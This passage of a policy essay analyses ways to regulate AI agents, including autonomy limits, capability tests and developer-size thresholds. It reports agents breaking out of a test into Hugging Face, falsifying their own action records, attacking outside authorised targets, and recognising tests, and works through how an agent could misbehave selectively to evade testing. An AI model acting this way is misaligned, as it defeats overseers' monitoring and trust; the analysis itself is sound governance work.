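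Testers have to vary the setting if the examination is to make up for what compute leaves out. Switching internet access, safeguards and contact with other copies on or off gives eight combinations, which is a manageable number. In July, however, the agents created a combination that OpenAI had not planned. Testers would therefore also have to find out what access an agent can obtain from each starting point, which takes longer.

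None of these requirements would apply to the company that gave 300 agents the passwords to its customers' databases, because the company didn't train a model, and the model's developer may not know what the company has done.

OpenAI's rule after the incident is based on capability and tool use, not compute. The company now monitors written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which it says may have critical cyber abilities, the requirement covers every run with tools. OpenAI can apply this rule because it has tested its models and controls the machines they run on. A state agency would first have to find out which models are that capable, and training compute is still one of the few things it could check before anyone has tested them.

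## Limiting how long an agent may act alone

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in, a number he calls the autonomy limit. A state agency could regulate agents this way without knowing how capable a model is or how much compute it took to train. Like a compute threshold, the limit doesn't require anyone to observe the whole environment, because an agent's actions are visible when it takes them. He would keep training compute as one part of a wider set of rules, and he offers the limit as a baseline for further research.

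### How the rule works

The designers first remove any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or calling an outside service, form the agent's action space, the set of things it may do on its own. Each must be acceptable when the agent does it once in normal circumstances.

A series of acceptable actions can still do harm. Suppose an agent manages a city's water supply and may close any of twelve valves for repairs. Closing one is routine, but if the agent has already closed eleven, closing the last cuts off the city. Osogami's rule doesn't depend on anyone checking how many valves are already closed. It uses only the length of the sequence:

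1. People gather evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions is very safe from any starting state that normally occurs without the agent.
2. Agents may then take up to T actions in a row.
3. An agent that hasn't finished after T actions must consult a human, and may go on only under careful supervision.
4. If sequences of T actions also prove very safe, the limit rises to T + 1.

A sequence of actions is "very safe" if any one further permitted action after it would still be safe. Closing ten valves is very safe. Closing eleven is acceptable but leaves no margin, because closing twelve is a disaster. The regulator therefore needs new evidence at every step. If repair crews sometimes have one valve closed already, each of these numbers falls by one.

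Osogami suggests that the starting state may matter little in practice, since some systems settle into the same pattern wherever they begin, but he admits that real environments rarely do. The starting state does matter for the valves, because a closed valve stays closed until someone opens it.

### Counting a coding agent's actions

The regulator must also decide what counts as an action. Osogami would probably exclude an agent's reasoning and count only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software and interactions with people, but he leaves the exact list open.

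Suppose a company limits a coding agent to 1,000 outward-facing actions, which don't include editing and testing code in its private workspace. The company asks the agent to move 400 customers to a new billing service. For each customer, the agent must read the old record, create a new one and send an email. If it handles the customers one at a time, it needs 1,200 actions and has to stop at the 334th customer. But it would more likely write a script that handles all 400 and run it once.

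| What counts as an action | Count for the script | Does the agent have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Each command the agent gives | 1 | No |
| Each outward call that changes something or contacts someone | 800 | No |
| Each outward call | 1,200 | Yes, at the 334th customer |

If running the script counts as one action, the agent could run 1,000 such scripts, making 1.2 million calls, before anyone had to look. The company could prevent this by recording every request that leaves its network. Even then, a single database command can delete one record or all of them. To count the deleted records, someone would have to inspect the database, which is the sort of observation the rule was supposed to avoid.

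Osogami writes that the action space "is clearly defined when an AI agent is developed". *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, also says that an agent's tools define its action space. The action space is clear if an agent can only look up and book flights, but an agent with a tool for running code can do whatever its machine and permissions allow. The definition in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes permissions and the systems an agent can reach, both of which can change after release. Osogami says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe, a standard that would rule out most coding agents if applied strictly.

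### Several agents, and what a developer would submit

When one agent passes its results to another and both keep acting, Osogami combines their actions into an action tree. If the branches feed back into one another, the tree becomes an action graph. Under the same rule, agents may produce a graph of N actions once there is evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions are very safe. If the billing agent split the customers among four copies of itself, each copy would make only 300 calls, but the graph would contain 1,200 calls and exceed the limit.

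A central controller could track the total. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, as the pricing agents of rival shops might if each learned to raise its prices when the others did.

A developer, or a company deploying the agent, would send the regulator a description of the action space, the autonomy limit with an explanation of how to count towards it, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. An agent that controls physical devices might get a much lower limit than one that makes pictures.

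Osogami expects companies to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. The same aim gives companies a reason to count a script as one action, so the regulator would have to set the counting rules itself.

### How much evidence a limit needs

The proposal seems to have received no published reply as of December 2026. Osogami himself raises some of the main objections by listing several problems as unsolved, but the amount of evidence the rule needs may be a bigger problem than he suggests.

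The rule requires evidence about all sequences of a given length. An agent with only 20 possible actions has 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten actions. For 999 actions, the number of sequences has 1,300 digits. Trials can cover only the sequences that agents choose, and a more capable agent or a hijacked one would choose others. The evidence therefore depends partly on which agents were tested, although Osogami wants the limit to apply "regardless of how they are developed or operated".

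Safe trials also give weak assurance about rare disasters. If n independent runs all end safely, one can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below about 3/n per run. Ten thousand safe runs would put that limit at about 1 in 3,300, which may be acceptable for billing mistakes. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a billion, a company doing 10,000 runs a day would need about 820 years of safe runs. These estimates also assume that the agent will behave later as it did in the trials.

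The rule relies on the same smoothness assumption as the compute version, but in Osogami's examples the compute limit rises tenfold at each step, while the autonomy limit rises by one action. If each step required a month-long trial, going from 1,000 actions to 2,000 would take 83 years. Raising the limit by 10% a month would reach 2,000 in eight months, but larger steps need a larger safety margin, and nobody has measured how quickly risk grows with the number of actions an agent takes alone.

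### Equal counts, unequal danger

Osogami grants that the length of an action sequence is not a direct proxy for risk, but argues that an agent can achieve more with more actions, so the number of dangerous sequences grows too. That is surely right, but we can infer little from it about any particular agent.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model rate nearly a million actions by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are rough, some of the actions may have been simulated, and autonomy isn't the same as how long an agent runs. Still, it makes sense that people supervise agents more closely when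 they handle dangerous chemicals than when they do routine jobs.

The same problem arises with the web-hosting company's agents. An agent with a password might wipe a shop's database in ten actions, while the read-only agent might make 2,000 harmless lookups. A limit of 1,000 outward actions would stop only the read-only agent. The limit would work better than a compute threshold for the 300 copies that shared notes, because their combined graph of 3,000 actions would exceed it.

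Agents with the same limit can also differ in how they behave when a task is too hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will attack something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A limit that suited GPT-6 Astra would probably be too loose for GPT-5.6 Sol.

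A regulator could instead require approval for each irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a sequence of 1,000 actions would contain about eight. Reviewing those eight would take much less work than reviewing all 1,000, and a person would see each one before it happened. But someone would have to know which actions were irreversible, and whether an action can be undone may depend on details such as whether a database has a backup.

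*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) focuses on an agent's whole path, including the type, input and output of each step. A rule on paths could forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read customer records, but someone would have to think of that combination in advance. A limit on path length also covers harmful combinations that nobody has thought of, if they are longer than the limit.

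### What a strict limit would cost

The best-known measure of how much agents can do without help is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It measures how difficult the task is rather than how long the agent works on it, and agents typically finish the same tasks several times faster than people.

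Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the length of tasks AI could finish, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. The second figure was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

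In practice, people have usually let agents work alone for much less time. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped or someone interrupted it. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though three months earlier that cutoff had been under 25 minutes. At one outward action every ten seconds, the agent would take 270 actions in 45 minutes, so a limit of 1,000 would have interrupted hardly any of these stretches.

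The limit would disrupt long unattended runs more. At the same rate, the 15.4-hour break-in to the UK institute's test network would take about 5,500 actions and need five human checks. But agents that spend days on a mathematical proof might never reach the limit, because most of their work is reasoning, which wouldn't count toward it.

A fixed limit would also go out of date. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, so if the number of actions grew in proportion to task length, the longest feasible tasks would need ten times as many actions a year later. The number of actions probably grows more slowly, because better agents waste fewer steps. On one test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A better agent therefore gets more done in 1,000 actions, just as a better training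 method gets more capability from the same compute.

Osogami says his rule is meant to slow the growth of autonomy. A few interruptions are worth accepting for an agent that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, but the case for them is much weaker for an agent that updates billing records. This is a good reason to set limits by type of agent.

### Whether the human check would mean much

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 5,000 outward actions a day. If a person had to check each agent's work after every 1,000 actions, the company would need about 5,000 checks a day. At 20 minutes per check, this would take about 208 people working eight-hour days, and they would have 1.2 seconds to review each action. At one minute per check, ten or eleven people would be enough, but each would have to review about 17 actions a second.

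Under that pressure, people will start approving everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of a clear risk that human reviewers will stop exercising judgement and "just rubber-stamp" what the AI suggests. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions.

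However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is a fair reading, and it suggests that someone who watches an agent work may supervise it better than someone who checks it only once every thousand actions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An autonomy limit doesn't distinguish between these roles. If clicking "continue" counts as human intervention, an agent could work for a month under a limit of 1,000. The regulator would have to specify what the human must examine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy.

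### Who keeps the count

Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes finishing its task within that limit. Companies that broke the rule would face penalties. But an agent strongly optimized to finish its task has an incentive to miscount, and Osogami lists how to make agents stop reliably as an open question.

The Hugging Face incident shows that this worry is realistic. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents falsified some of their own action records in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsifications they saw were small tests, but the counter still has to be kept where the agent can't alter it.

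The model's developer often can't track how long an agent has acted alone. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, so it can't reconstruct longer sequences of actions. The company running the agent would have to keep the record, and a regulator would find its logs harder to check than a cloud bill.

### What the rule adds to compute

Despite these weaknesses, an autonomy limit covers several cases that a compute threshold misses. Of the two payment agents, only the one with the bank login can make payments. The agent that learned to settle insurance claims with far less compute still has to settle each one, so its count of outward actions doesn't fall. The limit also applies to companies that build agents on other developers' models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that agents' risks often emerge when people use them in new settings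 or give them new abilities to act.

The attack on Hugging Face is close to what Osogami had in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, but that together they opened a way in. Under the rule as Osogami describes it, the regulator reviews agents before deployment, so legislators would have to extend the rule to cover tests like OpenAI's.

Even then, a limit of 1,000 actions per agent might not have stopped the attack. About 700 agents took part, according to Wijk and colleagues, so each took an average of only 25 recorded attack actions. The agents also did a lot of other work, and some might have reached the limit if all of it had counted. But others could have carried on, as one did when it took over from the agent that had started the message board.

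A limit on the whole group would have worked much better. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 3,779 actions on 9 July alone, and Dubach dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. A shared limit of 1,000 actions would have stopped them about two days before that entry. But OpenAI believed the agents were isolated, so it had no reason to add up their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and this case is similar, except that these agents cooperated deliberately once they found one another.

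OpenAI could have counted all outgoing traffic from the test without knowing which agents were working together. But with tens of thousands of agents installing software, the total would have quickly passed 1,000 even if none had misbehaved. A limit on connections to anywhere other than approved software sources would have been more useful, and OpenAI could have set it at zero because the agents weren't supposed to make any such connections.

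## Combining compute with capability tests and developer size

OpenAI could have blocked its agents' outgoing connections because it knew what the agents were supposed to be doing. A legislature knows much less, and it has to decide which companies and models a rule covers before anyone can apply such a limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study that Governor Newsom commissioned, lists four things a threshold can measure: the developer (its revenue or number of staff), the cost of the model, the model's properties (such as its score on a test of finding software weaknesses), and the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it).

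These criteria require very different amounts of information. A company's revenue is already in its accounts, but a test score requires running the model, and user numbers are available only after people start using the agent.

### Letting tests decide the duties

In a two-stage scheme, compute is used as a first test, one that takes little effort, to select models for closer testing, and the duties that follow depend on the results. The EU AI Act already works in roughly this way, since under Article 51 exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

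The Act doesn't specify how to measure those capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a method. They take a table of more than 30 models and their scores on four public tests. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between them. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most:

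| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 1.98 |

A model's score is a weighted sum of the fractions of answers it gets right on four tests, minus 5.25. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99, as an example threshold. A model that got 80%, 60%, 80% and 95% on the tests would score 2.51, well above that threshold.

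Testing would proceed in steps to save money. A model that scores below 65% on general knowledge would skip all further tests. The second step covers science and mathematics, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both steps would take the remaining tests, which include two for agents, one on fixing real software and one on machine-learning engineering.

The early exit makes the scheme easier to cheat. If the developer of the model above trained it to get only 64% on general knowledge, the model would leave at the first step, and nobody would calculate its overall score, which would have fallen only to 2.10. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, and they expect a low score to put off customers. The risk of losing customers is a good deterrent for a company that sells its model, but a weak one for a company that keeps the model for internal use,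 as OpenAI did with the model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face.

They also recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months, so that the label stays with the most advanced models and older ones can lose it. This follows the Act's definition, but a hacking agent that has lost the label to better ones can still break into a network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar moving definition, which covers models and whole systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Including whole systems makes it more suitable for agents.

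General ability is still only a proxy for danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can be well behind the leaders and still help with a cyberattack. He would give every general-purpose model some cheap ability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well or raised concerns would then take tests for specific dangers, as would any model meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, regardless of its ability.

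That last rule would catch many risky agents that a compute threshold misses, but it requires far more knowledge. The regulator has to learn where the model will be used, and someone has to decide in advance which dangers to test for. In 2025, Vanschoren wrote that tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

Capability thresholds can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Requiring tests for every model above a compute threshold removes part of this problem, because the developer no longer chooses whether to test. The developer could still test half-heartedly, so the regulator would need outside testers or a fixed procedure.

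### Agents that recognise a test

Cohen objected that an advanced agent will behave well in any test it recognises. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides reasonable evidence on how well models can recognise a test. It collected 746 records of chats and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions such as whether an interaction came from a benchmark or a live product. For each model, the researchers used the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the records. The model's score for a record was the share of its answers that were "test".

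The main result is the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did best:

| Developer | Oldest model in the study | Newest model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

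Some of this may come from the mix of records. Chats made up 76% of the test records but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agent run real would score about 0.60 from record type alone. The results are well above that, and stronger models have come out since.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers asked the models whether they were in a test. An agent in the middle of a task may never consider the question, or may consider it and behave the same way. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on recognition, assuming the models answered honestly.

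Other research suggests that models' internal activity differs between tests and real use even when the models aren't asked directly whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

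An agent could evade behavioural tests even if it can only imperfectly distinguish them from real use. Suppose an agent tries to misbehave only in real use, and its level of suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real tasks, far enough apart to give a score of 0.88. If it misbehaves whenever a task looks more like real use than a test, it will do so in about 20% of tests, and testers will soon catch it. If it misbehaves only in the 1% of real tasks that look safest, it will do so in only about one test in 30,000. A thousand tests would then have about a 3% chance of catching it, yet it would misbehave 10,000 times in a million real tasks. Nobody has shown that current models are this selective, but the example shows why a score below 1 gives little assurance that tests will catch misbehaviour.

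Tests of ability are less affected by an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, so only failures are in doubt. Regulators can use training compute to check low scores. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP does no better than one trained with a hundredth of that, a regulator should find out why. The training may have gone badly, or the model or its developer may be hiding what the model can do.

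Compute doesn't help in the same way with tests of behaviour, because larger models tend to be better at recognising when they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding that this ability grows predictably with size across four families of open models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating large AI developers as companies. In their example, the rules apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing broadly capable AI. The regulator doesn't need a FLOP total or any information about the agent or its environment.

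One argument for supervising AI developers is that they resemble banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its actions can make its products risky overnight. Agents are more like a bank's products, since a developer can change an agent's instructions, tools or monitoring at any time after release.

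Rules that apply to companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal its training methods, fail to vet its staff, or run dozens of small models together. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, because the monitoring was off and staff missed what was happening on an internal service. OpenAI would be a large developer by any sensible definition, whether or not the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

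Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models would also avoid some hard definitions. It is unclear how to count training compute when a run crashes and restarts, or when a model keeps learning from its users. Rules for models also have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and report sooner if it makes a decision that could greatly increase the risk.

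A spending threshold also has definition problems. A company spending just over $1 billion could try to get under the threshold by describing some of its research as ordinary software development or by dividing the spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and banking regulators already know how to look through subsidiary structures. They also expect few companies to be near the threshold, because they estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Disputes would therefore be manageable, though auditors would still have to argue about which employees' salaries count toward the threshold.

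The more serious problem is that the rule doesn't cover developers below the size threshold. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, many small companies will have them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. That may happen soon. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, suggests that open models trail proprietary ones by quarters rather than years. If the lag is nine months, a rule for large developers gives society about that much warning before a company of any size can run a similar model.

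### How legislators have combined size with compute

Legislators have mostly combined compute thresholds with developer size. New York's earlier definition of a large developer relied on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law uses $500 million in annual revenue instead. But a large developer must still have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

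Revenue is a poor measure of size for a laboratory funded by investors, which could spend $2 billion a year on research, sell nothing and avoid the heavier duties. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026, improves on this by including AI spending. To count as large, a developer above 10^26 operations must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the laboratory with no sales would still not count as large.

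The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The regulator must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but lowering it would require a new law. The regulator could, however, raise it in response to cheaper hardware, even though the evidence from 2026 suggests that 10^26 is already too high.

### Weighted scores and lists of triggers

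Another approach is to measure many things and add them up. Watson (2025), in *Beyond Compute*, proposes scoring an AI system from 0 to 10 on 13 factors and taking a weighted average:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Emergent capabilities | 11% |
| Autonomy and agency | 11% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 9% |
| Inference compute | 9% |
| Open-source availability | 9% |
| Value alignment | 8% |
| Deceptiveness | 8% |
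| Training compute | 7% |
| Architecture and size | 7% |
| Novel architectures and hardware | 7% |
| Distributed training | 6% |
| Training data | 4% |
| Scaffolding and tool use | 4% |

Scoring autonomy can distinguish between agents with the same training compute, such as the two payment agents described earlier, which are built on the same model. If an assessor gave a 2 for autonomy to the agent that only drafts instructions and a 9 to the one with the bank login, their totals would differby 0.77 points. Differences in training compute can change the total by at most 0.70 points.

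The weights are easy to dispute, however, because Watson doesn't derive them from evidence. It isn't clear why autonomy should count for 11% and tool use for 4%, or how an assessor would tell the two apart in an agent whose autonomy comes from its tools. She also doesn't specify whether a 10 for value alignment means well aligned or badly aligned. If it means well aligned, good alignment raises the score by up to 0.8 points.

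Adding the factors together is a bigger mistake than the choice of any single weight. A harmless research model that scored 10 on training compute, size, efficiency and data, and 0 on everything else, would get 2.7 overall. An agent that scored 10 on autonomy and deceptiveness, and 0 on the rest, would get 1.9. The example is extreme, but danger comes from factors in combination, which an average can't represent. A deceptive agent with no access to anything, for instance, can do little harm.

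The weights in the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose are calculated from data, but they reflect how models' test scores vary, not which abilities are dangerous. Watson's list also requires more knowledge than any other criterion here, because nobody can score deceptiveness without watching the agent deal with people or with a convincing imitation of them.

Legislators can list several triggers instead of assigning weights to criteria, as the EU AI Act does in *Annex XIII*. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, which could serve as another trigger. American rules on investment in Chinese AI have a simpler list. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026) reports that these rules prohibit certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than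 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

Whether a rule requires both triggers or just one can matter more than which triggers it uses. Suppose each of two triggers misses 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that applies when either trigger is met misses 9% of dangerous systems and wrongly catches 19% of harmless ones. A rule that applies only when both are met misses 51% and wrongly catches 1%. The laws that combine compute with revenue impose their heavier duties only when a developer meets both thresholds.

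In practice the errors aren't independent. Small companies tend to have low revenue, low research spending and low training compute, so a list with more triggers of this kind will still miss the same companies.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds but still prefer clear numerical lines to a test with many qualitative parts, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. They are right for any rule with heavy penalties, since a company can calculate its FLOP total before training but can't know how an assessor will rate its agent's autonomy.

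### Three agents under three rules

The differences are easiest to see with invented cases. Each scheme below uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

- **Compute alone.** The developer of any model above the threshold has duties for that model.
- **Compute plus tests.** Developers must test every model above the threshold, and only models with dangerous abilities bring further duties.
- **Developer size plus compute.** The duties apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and have trained a model above the threshold. They cover everything those companies develop and run.

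In the first case, a company that spends $4 billion a year on AI research trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it only in a chat window, with no tools. The model could break into a small company's network if it had tools.

The same company then uses that model to produce training text for a server agent with 8 billion parameters, whose training takes 10^24 FLOP in total. The server agent manages customers' computers with an administrator's password. Running continuously for 90 days at 50 tokens a second, it uses about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so adding its inference compute to its training total would make no meaningful difference.

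The last case is a start-up with twelve staff. It downloads an open model that a large developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, does no training of its own, and builds an agent that pays invoices from customers' bank accounts.

| | Compute alone | Compute plus tests | Developer size plus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Catches | Catches, if testers give it tools | Catches |
| Server agent | Misses | Misses | Catches |
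| Start-up's agent | Misses the start-up, but covers the model's developer | Misses the start-up, but tests the model | Misses the start-up, but covers the model's developer |

The chat model is the only one of the three that every scheme can cover, and it is probably the least dangerous as its developer offers it today. Covering it is still reasonable because the developer could add tools next week. For the same reason, testers should test the model with tools even if no customer has them yet.

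The developer-size test covers the server agent only because a large company made it. If a small firm had trained the same agent on answers it bought from the chat model, none of the three schemes would cover it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, include distillation among the loopholes they want to close. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a covered model, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, but legislators have since amended it to match California's more closely. A clause on distilled models would cover the small firm's agent if the regulator could identify the model that supplied the training text.

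Vanschoren proposes testing every general-purpose model, which wouldn't depend on knowing that. It need not cost much either, since Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a test as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days. The tests would have to include tasks that agents perform, because a small model can do badly on general knowledge and still run servers competently.

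The start-up is the hardest to regulate. Testing the open model before release might persuade its developer to withhold it or add safeguards, but nobody can recall the model once it is public, and the start-up could remove the safeguards. New York's law wouldn't apply to the start-up, which only builds on another developer's model. The baseline standards that California's review recommends for all AI companies could apply to it, and so could an autonomy limit.

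A rule aimed specifically at this agent would have to depend on its access to the bank login, which is a fact about its environment. The regulator can't detect that access from a FLOP total, a test score or a company's financial accounts. The start-up knows about it, and the bank could too if it required customers to declare which logins they give to agents.
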